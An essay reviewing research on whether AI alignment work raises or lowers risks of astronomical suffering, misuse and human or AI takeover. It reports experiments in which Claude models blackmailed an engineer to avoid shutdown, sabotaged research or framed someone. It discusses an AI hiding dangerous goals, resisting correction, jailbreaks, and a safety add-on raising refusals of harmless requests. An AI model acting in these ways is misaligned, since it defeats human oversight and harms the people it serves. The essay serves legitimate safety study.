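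DiGiovanni thinks that if people avoid s-risks, and particularly if they solve alignment, severe suffering might well disappear without any special effort now, because future people would have the technology and the desire to get rid of it. The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a more general version of this argument: as technology improves, avoiding suffering should become easier, so people would need to care only a little about suffering to prevent it.

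History gives a reason to doubt that aligned AI would prevent more suffering than it causes. 80,000 Hours argues that it would be suspicious if atrocities had occurred throughout history but ended thirty years ago. Recent atrocities also show that extreme suffering can exist alongside great wealth. Factory farming, for example, grew as people became richer.

### How likely would a terrible future have to be?

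Most of the suffering that AI could end is on Earth, but it might cause suffering across many galaxies. Even a small chance of suffering on that larger scale can therefore outweigh a large chance of ending suffering on Earth. Suppose all future suffering without advanced AI would total 1 unit, and aligned AI would remove 90% of it unless it led to a terrible future instead. If that future contained 10 units of suffering, AI would increase expected suffering once the chance of that future was above about 9%. The threshold would fall to about 0.09% for 1,000 units and roughly one in a million for a million units.

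This calculation leaves out happiness. If only suffering counts, aligned AI might seem like a bad idea, since few people could be confident that the risk was below one in a million. The risk would have to be much higher if happiness counts too. Suppose aligned AI also has a 50% chance of producing 1,000 units of happiness, and the terrible future contains 1,000 units of suffering. If a unit of each counts equally, the terrible future would need a probability of about 50% to make AI harmful overall. If suffering counts ten times as much, about 5% would be enough.

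The claim that aligned AI increases expected suffering is much easier to defend than the claim that it does net harm. Even a small chance of a vast disaster is enough to increase expected suffering. For AI to do net harm, it must also be true either that disasters are nearly as likely as great successes or that suffering matters much more than happiness.

### What the researchers estimate

In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) estimates a roughly 70% chance that settling space would cause more suffering than it reduced, even if humans or their descendants did it. The estimate deliberately leaves out happiness. Life on a planet uses only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, so a civilisation that captured more could run far more minds. If it ran a million times as many, and the average mind suffered a thousandth as much, total suffering would still be 1,000 times as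 great.

Other s-risk researchers disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* argues that s-risks are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. DiGiovanni writes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than extinction, though still worth preventing because so few people work on them. The two positions may be compatible, because a future can be bad enough to count as an s-risk without being one of the worst. DiGiovanni also thinks alignment is neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks. People with aligned AI could still mistreat digital minds, and developers might prevent an AI from causing suffering even if they can't fully control it.

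Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the most detailed criticism of this pessimism. They argue that future people may share our values or may care about things that seem pointless to us, but are very unlikely to want exactly what we consider bad. They therefore expect future people to use far more resources to deliberately create happiness than misery. Suffering would still occur as a side effect, but the happiness of minds designed to be happy might outweigh it. They conclude that settling space has positive expected value on most views that judge the future by welfare, though not on those that give suffering much more weight than happiness.

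Brauner and Grosse-Holz's argument is strongest against deliberate cruelty. It is weaker against indifference, since meat producers cause animals to suffer without wanting them to. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that side effects could be devastating. They also found that projecting today's world into space gives no clear answer. Their model's result is positive if an animal's welfare is weighted by its number of neurons, but negative if it is weighted by the square root of that number. A cow has about 3 billion neurons and a human about 85 billion, so a cow counts as 1/28 of a human under the first method and nearly a fifth under the second. Switching to the square root increases the weight of smaller animals far more.

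They also estimate that people would, on balance, relieve suffering on other planets. They assume that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on goals we would endorse after reflection as on the opposite goals. With a ratio of 10 to 1, people would cause more suffering than they relieved, by the same estimate. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between those ratios.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think there is only a little value in leaving the decision to settle space to future people, even though those people will know more and can stay on Earth if settling space looks dangerous. The people who would cause the most suffering are the least likely to hold back. Those who would refuse to spread suffering would probably have settled space fairly humanely anyway.

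Tomasik and his critics could both be right, since a future can contain more suffering than the present and still be good overall. Their estimates are about settling space, not aligned AI specifically. Aligned AI might lead people to settle space sooner, before they had learnt to care about digital minds, or it might give them a cheap replacement for meat before they left Earth.

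## Is rule by people with AI better than rule by misaligned AI?

Someone who fears that people with aligned AI would spread suffering or waste the universe might still want AI to be aligned, because misaligned AI could take over, which might be worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes the choice as a dilemma. People who fail to align an AGI may lose their future to it, but if they succeed, they give somebody enormous power, and plausibly "no human can be trusted with that amount of power".

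Whether rule by a few people with AI is better than rule by misaligned AI matters most to people who think that AI will concentrate power whoever controls it. Suppose, with invented values, that a future under misaligned AI is worth 5, one under a few human rulers is worth 3, and one in which people share power is worth 40. If every aligned AI ended up serving a few rulers, alignment would lower the value from 5 to 3. But nonplus estimated only a 23% chance that a tiny group would end up in control if people solved alignment. If people shared power otherwise, the expected value would be 0.23 × 3 + 0.77 × 40, or about 31.5. Rule by a few people would have to be worth less than about −112 for alignment to be worse than misalignment.

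In the LessWrong comments on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader suggested that anyone deciding whether to work on alignment should compare the average future under human-controlled AGI with the average future under AGI that controls itself. Another replied that they should compare futures in which people barely solve alignment with futures in which they barely fail, since extra work only makes a difference in those cases. An almost aligned AI is more likely to keep some human values, which usually makes its rule less bad, although it could also cause suffering that an indifferent AI would not.

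### Who would actually take over?

In the rough research note *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that a takeover by AI would be less bad than one by humans.

He starts by observing that today's AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people. Evolution favoured our ancestors for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people still often gain from selfishness. Developers, by contrast, reward AI for being helpful and honest. They can also watch its behaviour, and to some extent its thinking, far more closely than society can watch a person.

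A reader of *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* collected some relevant experiments. In one, GPT-3.5 played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. It cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In another, groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents reliably learnt to cooperate over several generations, but groups of GPT-4o agents ended up all betraying one another. This is weak evidence because the models are old, behaved very differently from one another, and had no money or power at stake.

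Future models may also be less kind. Davidson expects developers to train them largely on tasks such as programming, with software scoring the results. This would reward an AI for making progress every minute and for avoiding anything the task doesn't require. If an AI with mainly these drives took over, it might use the future for something of almost no value to people. The commenter evhub expects such training to make alignment much harder, and accepts Davidson's conclusion only if alignment is easy.

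Even if the average AI were better than the average person, neither would be the one to take over. Davidson therefore compares the AIs that would seize power with the people who would. Suppose we could score everyone's values, and that only those scoring below −1 seize power. The scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and the standard deviation measures how widely they vary. The average score below a cut-off *t* is then

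μ − σ × φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), with *z* = (*t* − μ)/σ,

where μ is the group's average, σ is its standard deviation, φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve to the left of *z*. The numbers below are invented.

| Group | Average score | Standard deviation | Share who would seize power | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs | 1 | 2 | 16% | −2.05 |
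| People | 0 | 1 | 16% | −1.53 |
| People, if they vary as much as AIs | 0 | 2 | 31% | −2.28 |

In the first two rows, the AIs are better than the people on average, but the AIs that take over are worse than the people who do. This is because AI values vary more, so the worst AIs are much further below the cut-off. If people's values vary just as much, the AIs that take over are better than the people who do.

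Davidson thinks AI values are more uncertain than human ones, since we know that most people like friendship, games and love, but not what a future AI will like. But people differ enormously in how moral they are, and those who would seize the world for themselves are probably unusually callous and self-obsessed. They might also want revenge, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. He adds that an AI able to take over would be too intelligent to make certain disastrous mistakes, for example in responding to threats. A human ruler could also avoid them by following an AI's advice.

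### What a takeover reveals about values

Davidson then criticises his own picture. Someone with wonderful goals also has a reason to seize power, since power would help to achieve them. Respect for the law and other people's freedom stops most people from doing so. The equivalent in an AI is largely corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. If an AI seized power, this would be strong evidence that its developers had failed to make it corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it good values.

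This changes the example a great deal. Suppose that power goes to the 16% of each group with the least respect for rules, and that respect for rules is also normally distributed and has a correlation of *r* with good values. If AI values vary twice as much as human ones, as in the first two rows of the table, the average score of those who take over is 1 − 3.05*r* for AIs and −1.53*r* for people. The AIs score higher on average when *r* is below about 0.66. When *r* is zero, the averages are 1 and 0, because taking over is then no evidence about values.

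The correlation may also be higher for people. Someone who would overthrow their government to rule alone is probably selfish in other ways, whereas an AI might resist correction because corrigibility is hard to teach, even if it had learnt kindness well. With a correlation of 0.3 for AIs and 0.8 for people, the average would be 0.08 for AIs and −1.22 for people. So an AI's willingness to seize power is not enough to establish that its rule would be worse than a dictator's. We can't tell from this calculation which takeover would be worse, because nobody has measured these numbers.

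A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* thinks Davidson is too confident that an AI would have goals people recognise as good. Systems that learn by trial and error often pick up goals their trainers never intended. For example, a system meant to identify tumours learnt to identify rulers instead. Researchers could work out what had happened in that simple case, but the unintended goals of a far more complex system might make no sense to anyone.

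The critic also thinks a takeover by AI is much more likely to end in extinction than a takeover by people. Hardly any competent person wants humanity to die out, and once people have food and safety, most of what they want requires other people, whether they want to be loved or feared.

Another commenter answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed them. If Hitler could have replaced anyone on Earth with beings he preferred, he might well have killed more than 95% of humanity. A dictator might also find AI companions funnier, friendlier and more attractive than human ones, and lose interest in keeping people around. The critic replied that a few survivors under a terrible ruler could still hope for a better world, while extinction would leave no one to hope for it.

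Human extinction matters more on some moral views than on others. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* tentatively finds that alignment work may have roughly neutral value for a total utilitarian, because it is unclear whether unaligned AIs would create less value than aligned ones. Alignment has a much clearer benefit for anyone who cares about preserving the human species or about people alive today. Aligned AI would probably keep those people alive and improve their lives.

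### The case for a benign ruler

Seth Herd (2026) is much more hopeful about human rulers. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd predicts a 90–99% chance of good or very good results if one person controls superintelligence for as long as they like. Herd puts the chance of a truly horrible person gaining that control at 1–10%. Herd would still prefer that nobody build such AI until people understand it better.

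Herd argues that most people wish others more good than harm, and that rulers have usually been cruel because cruelty was useful to them. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family, so he crushed his rivals first. Leopold II of Belgium brutalised the Congo for its rubber. Ignorance caused many other deaths. Under Khrushchev, a Soviet party chief promised to triple his region's meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

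A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and would not need anyone's labour. The AI could tell him the truth, and he could make all his subjects rich with a single order. Herd thinks the struggle to gain and keep power causes most of the corruption that historians attribute to power itself, and that "secure power probably purifies". Most people would rather be remembered as heroes than as villains if both were equally easy. Over decades or centuries, a secure ruler would listen to criticism, ask his AI whether the critics were right, and gradually become kinder.

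Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, defends a similar view in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026). CEV stands for Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which here means what Putin would want if he were wiser, knew every fact he cared to learn, and no longer had to protect his position. Habryka thinks Putin would then very probably want a world full of flourishing people, since Putin has friends and people he loves, and probably doesn't enjoy faking elections or getting rid of disloyal generals. Habryka would prefer this outcome to whatever today's language models would choose if nobody supervised them.

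Herd's optimism depends heavily on generosity becoming cheap, and a simple model shows how much difference that would make. Suppose a ruler divides all the world's resources between himself and everyone else. Each extra unit is worth less to whoever already has a lot (logarithmic utility), and he gives other people's welfare a weight of *w* compared with his own. He then chooses the share *s* for others that maximises

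ln(1 − *s*) + *w* ln(*s*),

which gives *s* = *w*/(1 + *w*). A very selfish man with a *w* of 0.01 would give away about 1%. If the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that 1% would be about 100 times everything people have today.

So a ruler who cared only slightly about his subjects could still make them very rich. The share he gave them would depend only on *w*, so it wouldn't grow as he got richer, and it would be zero if he didn't care about them at all. He would also decide alone what to do with the other 99%, which is nearly all that matters to someone who cares about the distant galaxies.

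### What rulers have been like

Part of Herd's case depends on who gains power. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guesses that about 1% of people have more sadism than empathy, but that the risk of such a person becoming ruler is about 10%, because they are over-represented among the powerful. Another commenter doubts that sadism itself helps people gain power. Politicians may need to be willing to hurt rivals, but those who do it for fun waste effort and get a bad reputation. Sadists may still be over-represented if, as DiGiovanni suggests, they are keener to gain power.

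AI could change what kind of person takes power. A commenter on *How to make the future better* suggests that taking over the world with AI might require less political manoeuvring and more technical foresight than past dictators needed, so the winner might not have worse values than average. This is plausible for the head of an AI company, but less so for a president or autocrat, who would have risen through ordinary politics, and nonplus attributes more than half of the risk to heads of government.

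Hereditary monarchs are useful evidence of how people use power when they haven't had to fight for it. The commenter who estimated the 10% risk looked informally at some who had led fairly comfortable lives, and thought about half were good rulers, while the others mostly listened to the nobles around them and neglected everyone else. Someone replied that people have always liked to believe the king is good and only his advisers are wicked, and that kings have encouraged this belief. The commenter gave no list of the monarchs or standard for judging them, so "about half" is little more than an impression, and it is well below 90% in any case.

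Leopold is a harder case for Herd. He was king of the Belgians while his agents killed and mutilated people in the Congo. He had to share power with a parliament in Belgium, but almost nothing restrained him in the Congo. His greed for rubber explains why he exploited the Congolese, and a ruler with superintelligence would not need rubber. But greed doesn't explain why he cared so little about their suffering.

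Herd's main example is Russian serfdom, which Herd admits to knowing about only from asking two AI models. The nobles seem to have been selfish much more often than sadistic. But Herd also says that they could have lightened their serfs' burdens without losing much comfort, and most of them didn't. A critic replied that people who hurt others for a small profit are evil in the ordinary sense, and that it is not very reassuring that future rulers will hurt us only when they gain something by it. Herd answered that a ruler with superintelligence would not profit from hurting anyone. That is true of money but less true of pleasures that require a victim. A commenter on *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* thinks many people enjoy terrorising others, and would prefer extinction to giving Putin AGI.

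Nobody has ever held secure and absolute power, so there is no direct historical evidence on whether it would improve a person. Herd lists several reasons to doubt that it would. Leaders tend to collect flatterers, defend their bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions, and they might order their AI to flatter them too. A devout ruler might deliberately lock in his beliefs so that he could never lose his faith. Habryka's argument has a similar gap, because an obedient AI would follow Putin's orders without waiting for him to reflect.

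### Do people differ enough to matter?

In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks whether human values are similar enough for a human ruler to be much safer than an AI. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, so an AI that vigorously pursued almost the right goal could produce a future with almost no value. If it had learnt everything about a good life except that people dislike boredom, it might repeat one perfect experience forever. Carlsmith points out that some people, including several of his friends, would be content with such a future. If small differences in values are enough to ruin the future, these friends would be as dangerous to Yudkowsky as an AI that wanted only paperclips.

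Like MacAskill and Moorhouse, Carlsmith is not convinced that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough, and calls the idea a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". An AI's values might become strange as it reflected on them, because nothing corrects a wrong goal the way experience corrects a wrong belief. The same is true of people, who also begin with conflicting wishes.

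Human rule is much better than AI rule only if value is fragile enough for an AI's mistakes to ruin it, but robust enough to survive the differences between people. That could well be true, since people share bodies, genes and much of their upbringing, and Carlsmith thinks a great many of them would create something far better than a world full of paperclips. But anyone who argues that misaligned AI would be disastrous because value is fragile should also be nervous about most human dictators. And if the differences between people are harmless, we should be a little more hopeful about an AI that has learnt human values imperfectly.

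Carlsmith suggests that much of the danger comes from giving anyone, human or AI, complete control of the universe. People have never had identical values, and they manage to live together partly because checks and balances stop any of them from gaining unlimited power. But a balance of power is not enough by itself. Some of those with power also have to care about good things, because a world divided among AIs that wanted only staples or drawing pins would be no use to anybody.

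A reader objected that if merely sharing the world with powerful beings who have different values were dangerous, population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, because every birth reduces their share of power. Few people would prefer a world of 800 million to one of 8 billion for that reason. This is a good argument against fearing all beings with different values, but it works best where no single newcomer can take everything.

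### How many people should share power?

Forethought has tried to estimate how many people with different values should share power. Sharing power has benefits even in a small group. The people around a lone dictator may depend on him and be afraid to argue, whereas a few dozen equals with different outlooks could challenge one another's values.

Larger groups are more likely to include someone whose rare moral view contains an important insight, perhaps that something other than consciousness matters. That person could use AI to develop the view and persuade the rest of the group. A single ruler could get the same benefit by having AI make the best case for every known moral view. But Forethought guesses that only between one person in 10 and one in 10,000 would do so.

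Sharing power among more people also raises the risk of including somebody who would destroy everything. If one person in a million would do so, the risk is 1% among 10,000 people and 63% among a million. Forethought thinks it fairly unlikely that anyone could cause so much destruction alone. Its models suggest that the best number of people to share power is between 10,000 and a million, if they differ as much as strangers picked at random. Forethought suspects the true figure is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the bad character of many people who seize it. Twenty-five colleagues who staged a coup would also have much more similar values than 25 strangers, so counting them as 25 people would overstate how varied their values are.

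Herd would rather have far fewer people in charge. Herd compares AI that can invent weapons and build better AI to "a gun that can turn into a nuke" and, like Bostrom, thinks preventing misuse might require watching everyone, which would concentrate power anyway. Herd also thinks a small group controlling a single AI would be much better if the group took its orders from a democratic process. Many people could then influence what the AI did without each having one that could build weapons. This would address part of Forethought's concern as well as Herd's, provided the group kept obeying the voters after it no longer needed them.

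The comparison with misaligned AI also depends on how many people rule. In Forethought's simple model of moral trade, a future under a single randomly chosen ruler achieves only 0.01% of the possible value on average. An AI that took over would do better by this measure if it had even a 1% chance of having the right values, and training on human ethics might well give it that chance. When 10,000 people share power, the model's average rises to 43%. An AI would need roughly a 43% chance of having the right values to match that, and very few people would be that confident about an AI that took over.

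## Can alignment research itself add to the danger?

Alignment research can make a takeover by AI less likely, but it might also make other disasters more likely. The paper *Misalignment or misuse?*, by the philosophers Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, examines this possibility. A misaligned AGI would have a reason to seize power, because power is useful for almost any goal. But a would-be dictator can't carry out a long plan with an AI that keeps pursuing its own aims, so he needs the aligned AI that this research is meant to produce.

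### Why this is a tradeoff and not a logical necessity

The philosopher Simon Friederich argued in 2023 that the danger of misuse follows almost directly from the definition of alignment. A completely aligned AGI tries to do whatever its operators want, and they may want to dominate everyone else.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this argument is too hasty. An AI is always aligned with some group, and it threatens the people outside that group because it gives their interests no weight. If the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, there is nobody outside it for the AI to threaten.

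Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI might be aligned enough not to seize power but too unreliable to carry out a complicated plot. Conversely, an AI that obeyed only occasionally could help someone make one lethal weapon and still take over later. An AI with "static" alignment shares its controllers' current goals but may not adopt new ones, while an AI with "dynamic" alignment follows its controllers as they change their minds. Dynamic alignment is far more useful to a dictator whose plans have many steps. But an AI with only static alignment may soon be at odds with the people it serves, which brings back the risk of takeover.

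So researchers could in principle reduce the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse. Whether their actual methods do so is an empirical question. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect that better alignment, other things being equal, lowers the risk of takeover but raises the risk of misuse.

### What the main techniques do

Most developers align their models by training them on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. In constitutional AI, another model does most of the comparing, guided by written principles. Developers use both methods to make models helpful, honest and harmless.

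Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to everyone, including terrorists. Harmlessness counters this, but users can easily get round it with jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards, or remove it with a little further training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model nobody had trained to be helpful or honest would be much less dangerous. "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", the paper that introduced constitutional AI, acknowledges that the method makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

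Representation engineering gives even finer control. Researchers find the patterns of activity inside a network that correspond to traits such as honesty or power-seeking, then insert the ones they want. Anyone who can make a model more honest this way can also make it more deceptive. Ordinary customers can't do this because they have no access to the network's internals, but the developer can, and so can someone who steals the model or downloads an open one.

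Robustness research seems less likely to add to the danger. It aims to keep a model's behaviour stable when the model receives strange or hostile inputs, so it makes jailbreaks harder without giving anyone finer control over the model's goals. But people would struggle to redirect a perfectly robust system that had bad goals from the start.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that they cover only a few techniques and that their conclusion is speculative. They are right that today's alignment methods are general tools for making a model do what its trainer wants. But in much of their argument, they compare a fairly well-aligned model with one too unpredictable to use for anything. Making a usable model slightly more reliable may add much less to the risk of misuse than making an unusable model usable.

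They don't recommend giving up on alignment. They propose a programme of "worst-case AI safety", which would look for ways to prevent a takeover without giving anyone finer control over AI. One option is AI control, which monitors and restricts a system on the assumption that it may be misaligned. They also want researchers to assess in each paper how malicious people might use a new technique, and safety tests to consider misuse by developers and people who steal the system, as well as by customers. They put most weight on governance, including slower races, independent risk assessments and clear liability for harm, which should reduce both risks.

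### How much extra misuse would cancel the benefit?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 100 and a takeover by AI is worth 0. A safety advance cuts the chance of a takeover from 20% to 15%, but raises the chance of a misuse catastrophe from 8% to 11%. If such a catastrophe is worth *M*, the advance changes the expected value of the future by

0.05 × 100 − 0.03 × (100 − *M*) = 2 + 0.03*M*.

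If misuse and takeover are equally bad, *M* is 0 and the advance adds 2 points. The advance does harm only if *M* is below about −67. The table shows how far the risk of misuse could rise before cancelling the benefit of a five-point fall in the risk of takeover.

| Value of a misuse catastrophe (*M*) | Break-even rise in misuse risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 10 points |
| 0 | 5 points |
| −100 | 2.5 points |
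| −400 | 1 point |

Someone who fears that cruel controllers would cause suffering on an astronomical scale might choose the last row or an even lower value. Someone who agrees with Davidson that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover would also put *M* below zero.

Even if alignment research makes misuse more likely, it does more harm than good only if that increase is large compared with the fall in takeover risk, or if misuse would be much worse than takeover. The balance may also change over time. Once the risk of takeover is down to 1%, further advances can lower it by at most one percentage point, but they might keep making AI more useful to dictators.

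### Does safer AI arrive sooner?

Alignment also makes AI a better product, so companies may build and release it sooner. Nielsen's main example is RLHF, which the researcher Paul Christiano began developing in the mid-2010s and which safety researchers saw as a way to align AI. Earlier chatbots were often offensive, but RLHF made ChatGPT polite enough for users, governments and the press to accept. ChatGPT became one of the fastest-adopted consumer products in history and helped start the race to build superintelligence. Nielsen expects this to repeat, with each new technique making a more powerful generation of AI acceptable to the public.

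Nielsen thinks many people confuse controlling AI with being safe from it. Control can contribute to safety, but treating it as the goal can eventually make people less safe. Nielsen argues that the danger comes from the destructive power AI makes available. Alignment does little to reduce that danger, and it makes the power available sooner, before governments have learnt to manage it. Nielsen suggests that researchers ask whether their work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens institutions and defences elsewhere. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have increased the risk of extinction or a comparable disaster, and desperately hopes to be wrong.

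A small change to the invented example shows how much speed could matter. Suppose the safety advance also brings superintelligence two years sooner, and the lost preparation time adds one point to each risk. The chance of a takeover then falls by only four points while the chance of a misuse catastrophe rises by four, so the advance has no net benefit if the two outcomes are equally bad.

The history of RLHF is good evidence that a safety technique can help a product succeed, but weaker evidence that alignment research has brought superintelligence much closer. Chatbot companies had strong commercial reasons to stop their products from insulting people, and would probably have found another way to do it. If that would have taken only a few months longer, the world lost little time to prepare. Some safety research may even slow AI development. For example, a demonstration that a model deceives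 its operators makes customers less keen to buy it.

Some critics conclude that alignment researchers should keep their methods secret because obedient AI could help dictators. They point out that a dictator with such AI would not have to worry, as Stalin did, about whether his subordinates were loyal, and could use it to process the information that overwhelmed Soviet planners. But secrecy would also keep the methods from careful developers elsewhere and leave a few companies as the only ones able to build AI that obeys them.

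### What if nobody solved alignment?

The most direct reply to these worries is that misaligned AI is dangerous whoever builds it. Companies have kept making more capable models although nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so a shortage of alignment research might just mean they build a misaligned one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare this to learning that superintelligent aliens are heading to Earth and could wipe out humanity if they chose. Even if nobody knew what the aliens wanted, the situation would be far too dangerous.

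Fear of a misaligned AI might still deter a would-be dictator who recognised the danger, but an overconfident one would go ahead, and everyone else would suffer the consequences too. This reply is much stronger if somebody will build superintelligence soon anyway. But if governments would halt development until alignment was solved, solving it would remove their reason to wait.

Another reply is that the same methods can align an AI with one person or with everyone. The AI has to interpret people's wishes sensibly in either case, so researchers who learn how to align it with one person may have solved most of the problem of aligning it with humanity. On this view, alignment research doesn't favour dictators, and laws and owners determine whom the AI serves.

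That is plausible, but the people who choose are usually the ones building the AI or paying for it. Obedience is also an easier and safer target. If a person can correct the AI's mistakes, its developers don't have to work out everything humanity values in advance. A project leader with no desire for power might choose an obedient AI out of caution. A less scrupulous successor could then inherit it.

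### AI that no individual controls

Friederich thinks liberal democracies that decide to allow AGI should consider never making it obedient to its operators. He uses Bostrom's distinction between transition risks, which arise while the world moves from one state to another, and state risks, which last as long as the state does. Misalignment is mostly a transition risk, because it nearly disappears once people know how to align AI and do so. Misuse is mostly a state risk, because even if the first people to control an aligned AGI are kind, they may change, or others may replace them.

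Suppose misaligned AI carries a one-off risk of 20%, and aligned AI carries a 0.5% risk of catastrophic misuse each year. The cumulative risk from aligned AI passes 20% after about 45 years and reaches 39% after a century. This assumes the annual risk never falls, but it might fall a great deal if early users of AGI built strong checks on its use.

Friederich instead proposes "symbiosis" with AI that serves society across generations and resists anyone who tries to take it over. One model is a university, whose academic freedom helps protect it from powerful people who want it to promote their views. Another is a constitutional court. The AI would have its own goals, including respect for human rights, and people would have to accommodate any harmless preferences that came with them, which might include opinions about whether people should live in big cities. The state wouldn't necessarily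 have to own the AI, just as either a public or a private company can run a reliable electricity grid.

Democracies would have to start regulating developers early, because if the first AGI obeyed its owners, they would be very powerful and probably unwilling to give up that power, and copies of the AGI might already have spread. Democracies would also have to avoid catastrophic misalignment, preferably while staying ahead of other countries. They could then offer those countries a share of the economic growth in return for respecting human rights. Admitting regimes that ignored those rights would make the project less able to protect people, but excluded regimes might build obedient AGI of their own. Friederich calls every step extremely hard, and later came to think that AGI development might have to slow down radically.

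This AI would be close to value-aligned, so its developers would face a harder technical problem than making it obedient. They would have to give it good goals without relying on anyone to correct it later, and a serious mistake could lead to the takeover they feared. Friederich answers that an AI might be more honest about its goals if nobody demanded perfect obedience, just as children in less punitive schools seem to lie less. This is only modest reassurance, because developers would still have to retrain or shut down an AI that admitted to dangerous goals, so it would still have a reason to hide them.

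### Teaching AI to refuse power grabs

A more modest option is AI that does ordinary work obediently but won't help anyone seize power illegitimately. Anthropic asks this of Claude in its constitution, a document about the values the company wants its AI to have. Such an AI would bring back one of the oldest limits on rulers, that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders.

It is hard to decide what is legitimate. If a general orders drones to arrest the parliament, nearly everyone would want the drones to refuse. But suppose two people claim to have won an election, a court supports one and the legislature the other, and each accuses the other of staging a coup. An AI that takes a side may decide who governs, but doing nothing helps whoever already controls the army.

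A company that wrote the AI's instructions would have great influence over such cases, though no one had elected it. A legislature could instead write the rules and say which court the AI should listen to. That would be more democratic, but a government that had filled the court with its supporters could then destroy democracy while following the rules.

The AI will also make mistakes. Suppose a government gives its AI a million orders, 100 of which are part of a plot. The AI recognises 95% of the plotters' orders but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would then refuse 95 orders correctly and about 1,000 wrongly, so more than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes. Officials would soon demand a way to override the refusals, and plotters could use it too. If the developers made the AI less suspicious, it would miss more of the plot, especially if the plotters divided their work into harmless-looking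 tasks, as Großmann's hackers did.

If an AI that suspects a plot refuses to help and explains why, people can usually do the job another way, although a government resisting a real coup might not have time. If the AI instead acts against the suspected plotters and is wrong, it has staged a coup itself. This is a good reason to train it only to withhold its help.

Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistake. Suppose 100 human officers each have an independent 20% chance of refusing an illegal order. About 20 will probably refuse, and there is almost no chance that all of them will obey. If 100 copies of one AI with the same 20% chance of refusing replace them, there may be an 80% chance that every copy obeys. Using models from different developers would restore some variety, unless they had all learnt the same blind spots.

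The hardest problem is that plotters might retrain the AI before giving it any suspicious orders. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can turn a corrigible AI to new purposes as well as correct it. An AI that resisted changes to its goals would be harder to misuse, but researchers usually treat such resistance as a warning sign of an AI takeover. Developers could keep the AI corrigible and require several independent parties to approve any change to its values, but the protection would then depend on those parties as much as on the AI.

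### Does this training carry over to new situations?

Nobody can train an AI on a real coup, so it would have to apply what it had learnt elsewhere. The most encouraging evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional scenarios, earlier Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers tried several ways to prevent this and measured how often the models blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

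They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour surprisingly little, from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also discussed its values and gave ethical reasons for its choice, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

The researchers got the same result with a twenty-eighth as much text by using conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. These conversations were very different from the test, in which the AI itself faced temptation. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. The result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude revised the answers to fit its constitution, the rate was 19%.

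In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In further tests, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training. So an AI can learn something more general than a list of forbidden acts, and it would need to do so to recognise an unfamiliar kind of power grab. But none of these tests involved a power grab. In the blackmail scenario, the AI does wrong to protect itself or its goal, whereas in a coup its operator would be asking it to do wrong, perhaps with a plausible legal argument. Kutasov and colleagues also say that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

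*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) tested whether similar material could prevent misuse as well as misalignment. They trained small add-ons for models with up to 8 billion parameters, using advice and stories based on Claude's constitution but no harmful requests or jailbreaks. On the main model they tested, the best add-ons helped the model resist jailbreaks spread over a long conversation about 30 percentage points more often, and almost stopped it from leaking embarrassing information to get its way. This is direct evidence against a strict tradeoff, since one kind of training reduced both problems. However, the model also refused 10 to 18 percentage points more of the harmless requests in the tests. Whoever runs the model can also turn the add-on's strength up or down, so a company could turn it up for a suspicious customer, but the add-on would not stop the company itself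 from misusing the model.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained a model partway through its development on documents about either aligned or misaligned AI. The effects tended to disappear once the model had learnt to reason, and it behaved about equally well in realistic tests whichever documents it was trained on. The conflicting results may come from differences in the models, the documents or the tests. Nobody can yet predict which lessons an AI will apply more widely.

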